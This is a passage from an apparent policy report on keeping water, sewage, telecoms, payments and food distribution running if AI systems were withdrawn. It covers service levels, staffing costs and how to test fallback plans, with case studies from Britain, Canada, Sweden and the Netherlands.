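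The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on Alternative Supply Operations* (2026) allows a water company to borrow tankers that have carried food-grade liquids, but only after cleaning, disinfecting and testing them. The company may never use a tanker that has carried anything else. Staff who handle the equipment need a hygiene qualification. They must disinfect the hoses, check the water before filling, and put "boil before use" notices on street tanks because people may bring dirty containers.

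Running the pipes by hand could be easier than delivering this much smaller amount by road. Suppose the city has three treatment works, with four operators at each, and 30 pumping stations, with one operator for every three. That makes 22 people per shift, or 66 a day over three shifts. The tankers would need 375 drivers a day, not counting the people who fill them or run the collection points. These staffing figures are invented, and the operators need skills that take much longer to learn than driving. But the comparison suggests that a water utility should pay to keep operators in practice before it buys tankers.

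The utility would have to pump more than 15 litres per person to deliver 15, because some water leaks from the pipes. If the city normally pumps 200 litres per person and loses 40 to leaks, it would have to pump about 55. The utility also has to maintain pressure, and many US states require at least 20 pounds per square inch. That lifts water about 14 metres, so tall buildings need their own pumps. The water utility's example plan keeps 60% of normal volume, which would be 120 litres per person. After leaks, about 80 would reach the tap, enough for drinking, cooking, washing and laundry.

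To keep demand within that limit, the utility would first ban garden watering and car washing, then restrict industry. Hospitals and dialysis patients have priority. WHO suggests 40 to 60 litres a day for each hospital inpatient, plus more for laundry and toilets. According to Reeves, London's emergency plan makes no provision for businesses. That is reasonable for a few days, but in a longer withdrawal the utility would also have to supply bakeries and food factories, or the food plan would fail.

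### What went wrong in Tunbridge Wells

The company could not replace piped water even for one town. On 30 November, the first full day, about 57,600 people had no supply, and the collection points handed out 226,320 litres of bottled water, less than four litres per person. For seven hours, about 55,000 people had only one collection point. The company had considered 18 sites but assessed them only after the emergency had begun. It used five, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate concluded that only two of the others might ever be suitable.

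South East Water argued that it had exceeded its duty. Its *Water supply interruptions in December 2025 and January 2026* reports more than 30 million litres supplied by tanker and bottle, and over 38,000 deliveries to about 5,000 customers on its priority register. The inspectorate objects partly because water pumped from a tanker into the pipes might give one customer 150 litres and another none, so the total doesn't establish that everyone got 10 litres.

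The breakdown shows what manual operation requires, although it had nothing to do with withdrawing AI. The inspectorate blamed the treatment failure partly on poor monitoring and a lack of *jar tests*, in which staff try different chemical doses on samples of water to find the one that works best. A utility that lost its AI would need staff who can do this. The site first shut down on 26 November, and customers lost their supply three days later, after the reservoirs ran low. Stored water therefore gives operators time to correct a mistake if they notice it.

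The company eventually restored the supply by sending out water that didn't fully meet the treatment standard and telling customers to boil it. This is a useful reduced level for any city, because people have enough water to wash and flush toilets and must treat only what they drink. It also works with rotating power cuts, since households can boil a day's drinking water while the power is on.

### Sewage

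The standards of 15 or 20 litres do not include water for flush toilets. WHO allows 20 to 40 litres per user per day for a toilet connected to a sewer. A city that relies on flush toilets therefore needs 35 to 55 litres per person per day even at the survival level, two to four times the Sphere minimum. The British duty does not specifically cover water for sanitation.

Sewers also need a regular flow of water to carry waste away, and Reeves warns that a long interruption to the water supply could affect them. This is another reason to keep the pipes running at a moderate level instead of trucking in the minimum.

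The sewage fallback should collect and pump everything that arrives, so that none backs up. Rain enters many sewers whether or not AI is running, so the level can't be set at a percentage of normal. Treatment can be reduced for a time. If staff can't run the biological stage properly, they can still settle out the solids and disinfect the rest. Reduced treatment harms the river, so the regulator should agree in advance how long it may last.

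### Which calls get through

Communications networks can carry much less than normal and still be useful, because a few kinds of traffic matter far more than the rest. A voice call needs something like 40 kilobits a second and a high-definition film about 5 megabits, so stopping one film makes room for 125 calls. But none of this works unless the core of the network is running. It holds the list of subscribers and handles the signalling, so the operator must restore it before anything else. The traffic should then have priority in this order:

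1. *Emergency calls* should work wherever there is normally coverage, through any company's network that is still running.
2. *Operators' own coordination* comes next, because the people repairing the telephone, power and water networks have to reach each other.
3. *Public warnings* can go to every phone in an area as a single broadcast, which takes hardly any capacity. Radio stations can repeat them.
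4. *Voice and text* for everyone else can run at a lower capacity. A text can wait a few minutes for a free channel, so the operator can ask people to text instead of calling.
5. *Data* comes last, but the operator should keep small amounts for card terminals and pump sensors, and drop video first.

A network failure in Canada is a good reason to put coordination so high. On 8 July 2022, a mistake during an upgrade shut down the core of the Rogers network, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. Many couldn't call the emergency services. Rogers' engineers relied on the same network to talk to each other and reach the failed equipment, which delayed the repair. Key staff should therefore carry phones on a rival's network, or radios that don't need a network.

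Without AI, the simplest way to run a mobile network is to freeze its settings and have engineers approve the few changes that can't wait. Calls would fail more often in crowded places because the network would no longer adjust as people moved around. The operator would also leave on equipment that software now switches off at night to save electricity, so backup batteries would drain faster in a power cut.

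Ordinary congestion could still block an important call on the day of a withdrawal, when many people will be calling at once. In the United States, CISA runs two priority services, one for landlines and one for mobiles, which put calls from emergency staff and infrastructure operators ahead of others. People have to enrol beforehand, so a water utility that plans to call back retired operators should enrol them now.

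### Backup power for telephones

A priority call can't get through if the nearest mast has no power. Governments have found it hard to agree on how much backup power to require. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Communications Commission ordered companies in 2007 to have 24 hours of backup power at telephone exchanges and eight hours at mobile masts. The companies challenged the rule, and it never took effect. In 2020 California required 72 hours of backup power for mobile networks in areas with a high risk of wildfire.

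The British rota for power cuts suggests a minimum battery life for masts everywhere else. The only telecoms sites on the UK Government's protected list are those of national importance, so an ordinary mast would lose power along with the street around it. Each cut lasts three hours, and reconnection can take up to an hour longer at higher levels of rationing. A mast therefore needs at least four hours of battery power, and may need ten hours if seven or more blocks are off at a time.

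The battery must also recharge quickly. Suppose a four-hour battery takes eight hours to fill. After a three-hour cut it has one hour left, and three hours of power add only an hour and a half, so it would run out during a second three-hour cut. South African mobile companies had this problem in 2023, when the country had rotating power cuts on more than 300 days.

Home phone equipment can fail before the network does. Under British guidance, telephone companies should give customers who depend on an internet-based landline at least one hour of backup for emergency calls. That minimum would cover only a third of a three-hour rota power cut, so those customers need a mobile phone or a bigger battery.

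For a longer emergency, the operator can give generators to a smaller number of masts that together cover most people. If a region has 400 such masts and each generator burns two litres of diesel an hour, eight hours of power cuts a day would use 6,400 litres a day. A tank with enough fuel for 72 hours of running would last nine days, so crews would have to refill about 44 masts a day. This is a modest amount of fuel, but the plan also needs drivers and vehicles. DSB's study also treats fuel as critical to backup power.

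### Levels for the three networks

The levels below are planning proposals that cover the withdrawal of all frontier models without notice. The guaranteed level assumes that nothing else has gone wrong, and the lowest acceptable level allows for a second problem, such as the loss of a large power station. An endurance of 180 days leaves time to train new operators if the withdrawal is permanent.

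| | Electricity | Water and sewage | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed level | 95% of normal demand, with protected sites always on | 60% of normal volume by pipe, about 80 litres per person at the tap; all sewage collected | Emergency calls, coordination and warnings everywhere with normal coverage; voice and text at half of normal capacity; essential data |
| Lowest acceptable level | 70% of normal demand, in cuts of about three hours | 50 litres per person by pipe, boiled before drinking; 10 litres by tanker or bottle where pipes fail, rising to 20 after five days | Emergency calls, coordination and warnings |
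| First to lose service | Homes and firms that are not protected, in rotation | Gardens and car washing, then industry other than food | Video, then other data that is not essential |
| Start time | Balancing at once; rota within 24 hours | 8 hours, with stored water until then | Frozen settings at once; priority rules within an hour |
| Endurance | 180 days | 180 days, with 30 days of chemicals on site | 180 days with refuelling; in a power cut, 4 hours at every mast and 72 at key sites |

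## Levels for food distribution and payments

People can't buy food if payments fail, so a planner should set the levels for food and payments together. Sweden has already set a reduced level for card payments, with specific numbers. Its central bank, the Riksbank, designed that level for broken data links rather than a withdrawal of AI, but most of the same choices arise in both cases.

### How Sweden's offline card payments work

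A card payment usually involves four parties: the customer, the shop, the *acquirer*, which handles card payments for the shop, and the *issuer*, which is normally the customer's bank. The shop's terminal sends each purchase through the acquirer to the issuer, which checks the card and the account and replies within seconds. If the link is down, the issuer can't make those checks. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* describes what happens instead:

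1. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN.
2. The card's own chip approves the purchase, up to a certain amount.
3. The terminal stores the transaction.
4. When the link returns, the terminal sends its stored transactions to the acquirer, which pays the shop. The issuer then takes the money from the customer's account and pays the acquirer.

The scheme has been in force since 1 July 2026. According to the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), it is meant to let people keep buying essential goods (food, pharmacy products and fuel) by card during disruptions of up to seven days.

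Two limits control how much people can spend. The *floor limit* caps each purchase and must be at least SEK 2,000, which matches a European standard of €200. The *offline limit* caps the total of a card's offline purchases and must cover at least what a household spends on essential goods in a week. It resets only when the issuer approves a purchase online. Shops must be able to store seven days of transactions.

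The scheme therefore has an output level and an endurance of seven days. Its start time is close to zero because the cards and terminals are prepared in advance. But the parties agreed only to "strive" for these measures. Banks may still be updating older cards, so some customers could have a lower limit than intended.

### What customers and banks give up

Contactless payments and phone wallets don't work offline, so customers need the physical card and must remember the PIN. Swish, a popular Swedish phone payment service, also needs a connection, though the Riksbank is studying an offline version. Drivers can buy fuel offline only at staffed petrol stations, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026).

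Many people under 18 can't use the scheme. An offline purchase can take an account below zero, so banks give online-only cards to customers who aren't allowed an overdraft. Children are the largest such group, but the rule also excludes some adults, who may well have little money saved.

The issuer bears the credit risk up to the floor limit, so the shop gets its money even if the customer's account is empty. Without that guarantee, many shops would probably refuse cards as soon as the link failed.

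Suppose, as an invented example, that people use five million cards offline in one week and spend SEK 1,000 on each, or SEK 5 billion in total. If thieves have one card in 10,000 along with its PIN, and spend SEK 4,000 on each, the banks lose SEK 2 million. If 2% of honest customers overdraw by SEK 1,000, the banks are owed SEK 100 million, though most of those customers will repay it. The two limits cap both risks, but in this example skipping the balance check exposes banks to far more than theft does.

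### Cash as a second fallback

The Riksbank also advises households to keep SEK 1,000 in cash per adult, enough for roughly a week of essential purchases. Its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) adds that people should have two cards from different networks, such as Visa and Mastercard. For a withdrawal of AI, cards from different banks would be better still, since two cards from one bank could both stop working if that bank lost its fraud checks.

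Cash helps only if shops accept it. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and chemists have had to take cash at staffed checkouts, with some exceptions, under a law described in the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. The law limits how much a customer can spend this way, according to Yttergren (2026), in *Ny kontantlag i matbutiker 1 juli 2026*. The day before it took effect, Ålandstidningen's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported that some food retailers still planned to refuse cash. The law does not cover petrol stations, and most other businesses can also still refuse cash, according to the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* A planner who counts on cash for fuel would therefore need a separate agreement with the fuel companies.

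About eight in ten Swedes have some cash at home, according to a survey in the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026*, but the survey doesn't show how many have enough. Getting more in a crisis could be difficult. In December 2025, just under 41% of the withdrawal points that banks count towards their legal duty were ICA supermarkets, where only customers of two banks can withdraw cash. Food and cash therefore partly depend on the same shops.

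### If the links work but the fraud screening is gone

Sweden's offline payment scheme would not start automatically if banks lost their AI fraud screening. Terminals must try to get approval online before they allow an offline purchase. If the data links still worked, a bank that refused everything it couldn't screen would decline the purchase. A shop could not safely force its terminals offline, because the agreement sets the floor limit for a breakdown in data communication, and the issuer might refuse to bear the risk in other cases.

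However, a bank could copy the scheme's limits and approve any purchase of food, medicine or fuel up to SEK 2,000 if the customer uses the chip and PIN, the account has enough money and nobody has reported the card stolen. The last two checks are database lookups that don't need AI. Customers would get better service than they do offline. Under-18s could pay, because the bank can see their balance, and the offline limit would not run out.

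Online shopping and bank transfers are harder to protect because they don't use the chip. A bank could make customers confirm every online purchase in its app, and hold the first transfer to any new recipient for a day. Thieves would soon learn the rules and keep purchases just under the limit, at SEK 1,999 for example, and criminals with their own copies of an AI model would keep using them despite an order to switch it off. Staff would need to review the limits every week or so.

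The simplest improvement would be to add the loss of fraud screening to the events that trigger the Swedish agreement, with the same rule on who bears the risk. Otherwise, on the first day of an AI withdrawal, banks and shops would have to negotiate who bears it.

### After the seventh day

Day eight brings new problems only if the links are still down. By then, customers may have reached their offline limits, terminals may run out of storage, and shops may run out of money. A shop that sells SEK 100,000 of goods a day by card is owed SEK 700,000 after a week without links, but still has to pay its staff and suppliers.

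Sweden's defence planning assumes that a war in Europe could seriously affect society for at least three months, about 13 times as long as the scheme is designed to last. Brief connections could extend the scheme. If a district had working links for a few hours twice a week, terminals could send their stored transactions, and a purchase during those hours would reset the limit on the buyer's card. A satellite link at each supermarket would allow both at any time.

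Cash can't fill the gap unless it circulates. Thirteen weeks of essential purchases would take SEK 13,000 per adult, which few households will keep at home. Someone has to collect the notes from shops, count them and return them to withdrawal points. The Riksbank's contingency rules already cover companies that do this work, and it plans to bring in updated rules in January 2027. But cash transport could fail too, and the planning assumptions quoted in the Swedish Food Agency's *Kost vid höjd beredskap* (2021) include nationwide interruptions to both electronic payments and the flow of cash.

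### Wages, benefits and payments between banks

Offline cards let people spend money but not receive it. Wages, pensions and benefits are easier to keep going than card payments, because most go to the same people every month on dates the payer knows in advance. An employer or benefits office that loses its AI can repeat last month's payments. New claimants have no previous payment, so a benefits office could give them a flat advance and correct it later.

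The bank's fallback is to let through any wage or benefit payment that has the same recipient and roughly the same amount as last month. Suppose a bank handles a million such payments and 3% don't match. If each of those 30,000 takes three minutes to check, the work takes 1,500 hours, which is one day for about 190 people or three days for 63. A household with a week's cash or an offline card could wait three days, so the plan can allow that delay for payments that need checking.

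Banks settle what they owe each other through accounts at the central bank, in Sweden's case in a system called RIX. Moving money between those accounts is bookkeeping and shouldn't need AI. But a bank may use AI to screen large payments or to predict how much money it will need in its account that day. Without that prediction, it can hold more money in the account. A sensible level for the fallback is the Bank of England's limit, which requires critical payments to go through by the end of the day they are due.

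Card payments currently settle outside RIX, though the Riksbank would like that to change. A planner therefore has to check whether a second settlement system depends on AI. Individual banks need checking too, because problems at single banks left some customers unable to pay in 2025, even though the shared infrastructure had few disruptions.

### How much food people need

A food fallback should first provide enough energy. Livsmedelsverket explains that most vitamin and mineral deficiencies take more than three months to develop, while too little energy causes hunger and weight loss within days. It estimates the average person in Sweden needs about 2,350 kilocalories a day. Under heightened alert, the legal state Sweden declares when war threatens, the figure rises by about 100 because more people do physical work.

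Shops and kitchens have to receive more than this, because people don't eat everything. Sweden's normal supply is 3,126 kcal per person per day, of which people waste between 550 and 800 kcal. The agency calculated what would happen if supply fell.

| Cut in supply | Energy supplied per person per day | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,126 kcal | Enough, with waste |
| 25% of every food | 2,345 kcal | Hunger, stress and weight loss, because there is no margin for waste |
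| 50% of meat and dairy, 75% of mainly imported fruit and vegetables, 10% of the rest | 2,412 kcal | Much the same, with more risk of deficiencies later |
| 50% of every food | 1,563 kcal | A famine |
| 75% of every food | 781 kcal | Too little for survival |

The third row is the most useful for planning. Its cuts fall mainly on foods that spoil quickly, while foods such as bread, pasta, potatoes and oil lose only 10%. This leaves slightly more food energy than an even cut of 25%, because, according to the agency, cereal products provide about 29% of Sweden's food energy and vegetables only 3%.

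United Nations agencies plan emergency rations at 2,100 kcal per person a day, and Swedish officials once proposed the same amount as a minimum for crises of about three days. About half the gap between 2,100 and Sweden's normal need is due to body weight. At a healthy average weight, Swedes would need about 2,200.

The agency accepts a lower intake for a few days to a couple of weeks for well-nourished people, but expects serious harm among small children, pregnant women and people who are already undernourished. About 15% of the population can't eat every kind of food, and some infants depend on formula, so some people may get nothing they can eat even when the average intake is adequate. The agency concludes that Sweden should plan for more than survival. Norway's standard of a nearly normal diet goes further, but Norway doesn't quantify it.

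People need more food energy in cold homes. The agency adds 100 kcal for every five degrees below 20°C, or about 400 kcal at Stockholm's average winter temperature. Homes would rarely get that cold, but a plan for winter power cuts combined with reduced food supplies should allow for some of this increase.

Given these figures, 90% of normal supply, or about 2,800 kcal per person per day, is a reasonable level to guarantee. If people cut their waste to 350 kcal, much less than usual, they would eat about 2,450. With the same waste, they would eat about 2,150 at 80% of normal supply. That is slightly more than the UN ration and tolerable for two weeks at most.

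### Supplying shops without AI forecasts

Existing food would remain if AI were withdrawn. Livsmedelsverket's *Livsmedelsförsörjningen i siffror 2025* (2025) reports that Sweden's own farms and food industry produce enough to cover the population's energy needs. The fallback must get food to the right shops with far fewer decisions. Suppose a supermarket chain has 400 shops, each selling 20,000 products.

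#### Ordering

If software sets the quantity of each product for each shop every day, it makes eight million decisions a day, too many for staff to take over. Without it, the chain can cut its range to 2,000 products and give each shop a *standing order*, which repeats the same quantities on the same weekdays, based on past sales. Shop managers then change only the quantities that are clearly wrong. If that is 5% of the range each week, each manager changes 100 quantities, which might take two hours.

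A standing order doesn't adjust for the weather, holidays or other factors the AI would have used in its forecast. The table shows the effect on a product that doesn't keep, such as lettuce. The shop sells an average of 100 units a day, and the typical forecast error is 10 units with AI and 25 without. The calculation assumes errors follow a bell curve.

| Method | Lettuces ordered per day | Thrown away on average | Customers who miss out on average |
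|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | 110 | 11 | 1 |
| Generous standing order | 125 | 27 | 2 |
| Tight standing order | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Without AI, the shop must either throw away more than twice as many lettuces or disappoint ten times as many customers. It can sell unsold rice the next day, though, so the chain should order extra food that keeps and limit its orders of food that spoils. Losing lettuces means losing money and vitamins, but very few calories.

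#### Warehousing

If a warehouse stocks 2,000 products instead of 20,000, each can have a permanent place, and staff can find it from a printed list. Sending whole cases or pallets saves more work, though small shops will get too much of some things. This works only if people can reach the shelves. If robots do all the lifting and can't run without the AI, the chain needs another warehouse or a manual way to control the robots.

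#### Routing

A lorry with ten stops can visit them in more than 3.6 million different orders, and software can look for a short route every morning. Without the software, the driver can follow a fixed round, visiting the same shops in the same order on the same days. The route will be longer than it needs to be on some days, and the lorry must have spare room for busy days. If lorries run 75% full instead of 90%, a chain needs 48 rounds to deliver what it used to deliver in 40. If it has only 44 lorries, it can deliver dry food less often and keep the daily rounds for milk and bread.

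#### In the shop

Staff count stock by hand and phone the warehouse when something runs out. Prices should stay fixed for at least a week, so that labels and tills agree. The shop can also limit how much of the most important foods each customer buys. Livsmedelsverket warns that hoarding lets people with more money take more of the food, and that shops may have to close to avoid looting.

The 2,000 products in the shorter range must not be picked by sales alone, because that could leave out gluten-free bread or infant formula. Standing orders for schools and for older people who get meals at home should come first. Swedish schools serve about 1.3 million lunches a day in term time, so they are a large and predictable part of the work.

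### What happened when retailers lost their systems

In October 2026 Albert Heijn, a large Dutch supermarket chain, switched off some of its systems after a cybersecurity incident. This resembles a withdrawal of AI because the company still had its food, lorries and staff. Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn waarschuwt voor lege schappen komende dagen* (2026) reported that the company lost its websites and apps on Sunday 11 October and that several distribution centres had stopped by Monday. The company expected frozen food, bread and long-life products to remain easier to find than fresh food.

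By Tuesday some prices were wrong, and a shop in Utrecht had received no new fruit or vegetables, according to Hart van Nederland's *Lege schappen bij Albert Heijn* (2026). Deliveries of long-life food had resumed by Wednesday, but fresh food took longer. Experts put the damage by then at €10 million or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn krijgt bevoorrading weer op gang, versproducten volgen later* (2026). On Thursday Albert Heijn announced that shops were getting full deliveries again. Hart van Nederland's *Wanneer bezorgt Albert Heijn weer?* (2026) reported that some shelves were still empty on Friday and that home delivery was not due to resume until the second half of the next week.

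*Ahold Delhaize IT outage* (Van Rompaey, 2026) reports that shops at Delhaize, a Belgian chain with the same owner, kept receiving deliveries. A group that runs several chains may therefore be safer if the chains don't share all their systems.

The Dutch case suggests that a fallback for food distribution has about two days to start before fresh food runs short. *Access to food during a crisis*, from Sweden's civil defence agency (MCF), likewise predicts that shelves will be empty after a few days without deliveries, and advises people to keep a week's food at home. The time available could be longer than two days, because Albert Heijn lost more than AI in the Dutch case, or shorter, because its customers could go to unaffected chains.

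Running food supply by hand also costs money. After a cyberattack in April 2025, the British retailer Marks & Spencer fell back on manual processes and told investors that it had less food available and higher waste and logistics costs. This matches the lettuce example, though the company did not say how much of the waste came from poorer ordering.

Refrigeration needs a separate check. In November 2026, the Irish chain SuperValu removed chilled and frozen food from 13 stores after a cyberattack on their fridges (The Irish Times, *Supervalu removes frozen and chilled food from shelves at 13 stores*, 2026). The attack also affected chains in Sweden, Belgium and Luxembourg (Campbell, *SuperValu among several supermarkets hit by Europe-wide cyberattack*, 2026). If AI controls a shop's fridges, the shop needs a simple thermostat that works without AI, and staff who write down the temperature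 several times a day.

Even plenty of notice may not be enough for a company that waits until the order comes to build its fallback. Saran (2026), in *Asda's supply chain woes bring lessons for IT project planning*, reports that the British chain Asda prepared for its move to a new cloud-based system for running the business but still had months of supply problems. A chain should therefore write its standing orders and fixed rounds now, update them each season, and try them in a few shops.

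### Sharing food between chains

If several grocery chains are short of lorries, they could save trips by sharing them, but competing companies can't freely plan their supplies together. Svensk Dagligvaruhandel, the Swedish grocers' association, wants a new level of readiness between peacetime and heightened alert that would give companies a legal framework for joint planning. The proposal would suit a withdrawal of AI, because that could easily happen in peacetime, when wartime powers don't apply.

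Jordbruksverket (2024), Sweden's agriculture agency, found that officials would also have to design a rationing system and practise its routines before a crisis. If AI were withdrawn, a simple starting rule would be to divide food among shops in proportion to last year's sales, then add more for areas with only one shop. State reserves, such as those in the law proposed in the Swedish government's *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan*, would help more if food were scarce than if warehouses were full but nobody could plan deliveries.

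### Levels for the two functions

These proposals use the same assumptions as those for electricity, water and communications. The amounts are for Sweden, and another country would need its own figures for food energy and household spending.

| | Food distribution | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed level | 90% of normal energy, about 2,800 kcal supplied per person per day; infant formula and special diets in full | Chip-and-PIN purchases of food, medicine and fuel up to SEK 2,000 each; wages and benefits on the due date, or within three days if they need checking; critical payments between banks by the end of the day |
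| Lowest acceptable level | 80% of normal energy, about 2,500 kcal, for two weeks at most | A week of essential purchases by offline card or cash; wages and benefits within three days, as a repeat of the last payment |
| First to lose service | Fresh food that spoils quickly, most brands, and home delivery for people who can get to a shop | New credit, large transfers to new recipients, and online shopping for non-essential goods |
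| Start time | Standing orders within 24 hours and fixed rounds within 48, with shop stocks until then | Fixed rules within an hour; offline cards at once |
| Endurance | 180 days, with a more varied range before day 90 | 180 days with working links; 7 days without them, or longer if terminals can connect briefly each week |

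## Costing, testing and judging a fallback plan

Staff are usually the largest cost of a fallback, because some posts need someone on duty day and night. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 36 of them, one such post takes 168 ÷ 36, or about 4.7 people. Leave, illness and training might take up eight weeks of each person's year, which would raise the figure to about 5.5.

### What two levels cost one water utility

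Suppose the water utility serves 250,000 people. Without AI, it needs six posts to supply 60% of normal volume safely: one in the control room, two for dosing and testing, two for the pumping stations and one for repairs. Three posts are enough for the lowest acceptable level of service, at which customers boil their drinking water. The utility already fills two posts on every shift.

The table compares two ways of finding the extra people. Full-time staff cost $90,000 a year each. A reservist, such as a recent retiree or an employee from another department, gets $9,800 a year for 12 days of practice and a promise to come when called. The utility assumes a quarter of its reservists won't be able to come. All the figures are invented.

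| | 60% of normal volume, safe to drink | Lowest level, boiled before drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Posts filled round the clock | 6 | 3 |
| People needed, before leave and training | 28 | 14 |
| People needed, after leave and training | 33 | 17 |
| Already employed | 11 | 11 |
| Extra people needed | 22 | 6 |
| Yearly cost as full-time staff | $1,980,000 | $540,000 |
| Reservists to recruit | 30 | 8 |
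| Yearly cost as reservists | $294,000 | $78,000 |

The utility can use reservists only because its stored water gives it eight hours to call them in. If the fallback had to start within minutes, the extra people would have to be on site all the time, so a larger reservoir can save wages. If AI were actually withdrawn, the utility would also have to pay the reservists for their work, about $1 million for 22 people over 180 days.

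The other costs are smaller:

- basic controllers and hand tools cost $400,000 and last ten years, or $40,000 a year;
- a contractor who can repair the controller's code costs $30,000 a year;
- a larger chemical store costs $8,000 a year;
- running the plant by hand for 12 days a year gives up about $39,000 of the $1.2 million that AI saves each year on power and chemicals.

With reservists, the higher-level fallback costs a total of about $411,000 a year ($1.64 per resident) and the lower-level one about $195,000 ($0.78 per resident). If the AI has also replaced 22 operators, it saves the utility about $3.2 million a year in total. The higher-level fallback would use about an eighth of that saving with reservists, but two thirds with full-time staff.

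Keeping an older process in use for practice also sacrifices some efficiency. CISA describes a fictional operator that wants AI to cut generator maintenance costs by 15%. If that operator kept its old maintenance schedule for one generator in ten, it would lose a tenth of the saving, or 1.5% of its maintenance costs.

Small utilities have a harder problem. *The Day It Goes Sideways* (Goodman, 2026) describes a composite water system that serves about 25,000 people with 11 employees and no overnight shift. Staffing three posts around the clock would take more people than it employs. Such a utility gains more from simple automation that can run overnight, since each round-the-clock post the automation replaces saves 5.5 people. WaterISAC's *Peer Use Case* describes a treatment plant in Haverhill, Massachusetts, with ten staff, which prepared during the pandemic to operate with one person on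 site.

### Who should pay

Private companies own or run about 80% of US critical infrastructure, Representative Andrew Garbarino said in FDD's *Cyber Catastrophe Recovery*, a 2023 discussion of the missing US economy plan. Other people get most of the benefit of a fallback, so a company may sensibly decide not to buy one.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a withdrawal that would cost the city $100 million without a fallback. The utility would bear $5 million of that in lost sales and penalties. A fallback that prevented the whole loss would be worth $1 million a year to the city but only $50,000 to the utility, which would have to pay $411,000 a year for it. The utility would gain by paying only if the yearly chance of a withdrawal exceeded 8%.

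An operator without a fallback may expect to keep its AI, because regulators will hesitate to order a shutdown that would cut off a city's water. In a competitive trade such as groceries, a company that pays for a fallback may also lose customers to rivals that charge less because they don't have one.

Governments can respond in three main ways.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
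| Mandate | The operator, then its customers through higher prices | Competitors face the same duty | Operators may do only enough to pass an inspection |
| Public payment | Taxpayers | People who benefit without being customers contribute | A government can cut the money in any budget, or pay for work that firms would have done anyway |
| Voluntary agreement | The members, in shares they negotiate | Members can start without waiting for a law | The least prepared firms can stay out |

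Voluntary agreements suit a few firms that depend on each other, as with Sweden's offline card payments, but are less promising for thousands of separate waterworks. The US version of CI Fortify, which is voluntary, asks operators to prepare for isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. According to daily.dev's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation*, experts see two major barriers to the initiative: the cost of backup systems, and the fact that most operators don't fully know what their control systems depend on.

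For functions that people would die without, a mandate is the best starting point, because the operators with the least reason to prepare can't opt out. Small utilities would also need public money. If a town of 25,000 had to pay the same $195,000 as the city for the lowest level, it would spend $7.80 per resident, ten times as much per resident as the city. The government could hold back part of the money until the utility has demonstrated that level in a test.

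### Four tests, from the weakest proof to the strongest

#### Paper review

Reading the plan can reveal a missing entry or a miscalculation, such as a staffing figure that leaves out holidays, but not whether the people listed can do the work.

CISA's *Emergency Services Sector Continuity Capability Evaluation* (2025) is a detailed paper review in which emergency services assess themselves on 53 practices in 11 areas, answering yes, no or not applicable to each. The questions about authority are useful in planning for a withdrawal of AI. For example, an organisation should document in advance who may make key decisions, and name at least three possible successors for each leadership post.

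None of the 53 practices mentions AI or requires a measured level of service. An organisation can answer yes while some weaknesses remain, and CISA suggests closing gaps only in areas that score below 80%. The area for tests and training has five practices, so an organisation could score 80% there even if its staff had never shown they could do their emergency jobs. Each organisation controls its own results, which are meant to be confidential, so the public can't use them to compare services.

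#### Table-top exercise

In a table-top exercise, managers talk through an imagined withdrawal of AI hour by hour. They may discover that two organisations each expect the other to act, or that nobody knows who can approve a boil-water notice. But the times they give are estimates, and a manager who says that switching to manual control takes two hours may be basing that on staff who have since left.

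Discussion and modelling can still change a plan. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 test in which firms modelled corrupted data in a British retail payment scheme. The test found that firms should prepare another way to pay and also reduce the harm to customers, for example by giving them credit. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee then revised its limit for payment disruptions. The 2026 test covers disruption at a cloud provider and other outside companies, and the Bank will publish the findings in summer 2027.

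None of this directly tests whether banks can work without AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's separate simulations of AI risk will focus on "herding", in which many traders act alike. Mills (2026) reported in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that the largest US banks have plans to keep operating after a large attack, but the article gives no test results.

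A simulated drill is more demanding because people have to do some of their real jobs. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, held a two-day drill in May 2026 that assumed a blackout across its whole region. The drill let power companies check their restoration plans and find problems (Thomas, 2026, *2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary*). The organisers had checked everyone's telephone numbers the day before, and participants earned continuing education credit. A grid operator could run a similar drill with its AI tools switched off, at little extra cost.

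#### Partial withdrawal on a live system

The next step is to switch off AI in part of a working plant, such as one pumping station for a day or chlorine dosing for one shift. This shows how much water the fallback delivers, how long it takes to start and whether the staff still have the skills to run it. The utility should decide beforehand which readings would lead it to switch the AI back on, and have an outsider record the output.

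One successful test proves little, especially if managers choose their best operators for it. If one shift in five couldn't run the plant by hand, a test on a random shift would still succeed 80% of the time, but ten such tests would all succeed only about 11% of the time. Regular tests can be simple. FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), advice for Florida water utilities, recommends monthly skills tests on where to take samples and which field tests to run.

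A short test, like an isolation drill, can miss AI that is still running elsewhere in the plant. It also can't show whether operators could keep working and chemicals would keep arriving for months.

#### Full withdrawal for the stated endurance

Only withdrawing AI completely for the full period the plan covers can show that the fallback lasts that long. For the invented utility, 180 days would cost about $1.6 million in wages and lost savings, so few operators would agree to it. A 30-day test would cost about $260,000 and give staff time to work through several rotas and the plant time to receive new chemicals, but it would not show whether the fallback could last the other 150 days.

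Even a 180-day test at one utility would be easier than losing AI across the whole economy, because the utility's suppliers and neighbours would still have AI. Water, electricity and telephone companies could test some of the effects of a wider loss by switching off their AI together for a few hours.

In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Cyber Security Centre encourages operators to prepare to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The centre expects staff to do many automated tasks by hand, and warns that staffing levels may make complete isolation difficult at first. A long test has its own risks, because isolated systems can miss security updates and removable drives can bring in malicious software, as the centre notes in its 2026 guide. CISA has begun pilot assessments with operators it has not named, according to Particle.news' *CISA Launches ‘CI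 Fortify’ to Help Critical Infrastructure Run for Weeks*.

### What unplanned tests have shown

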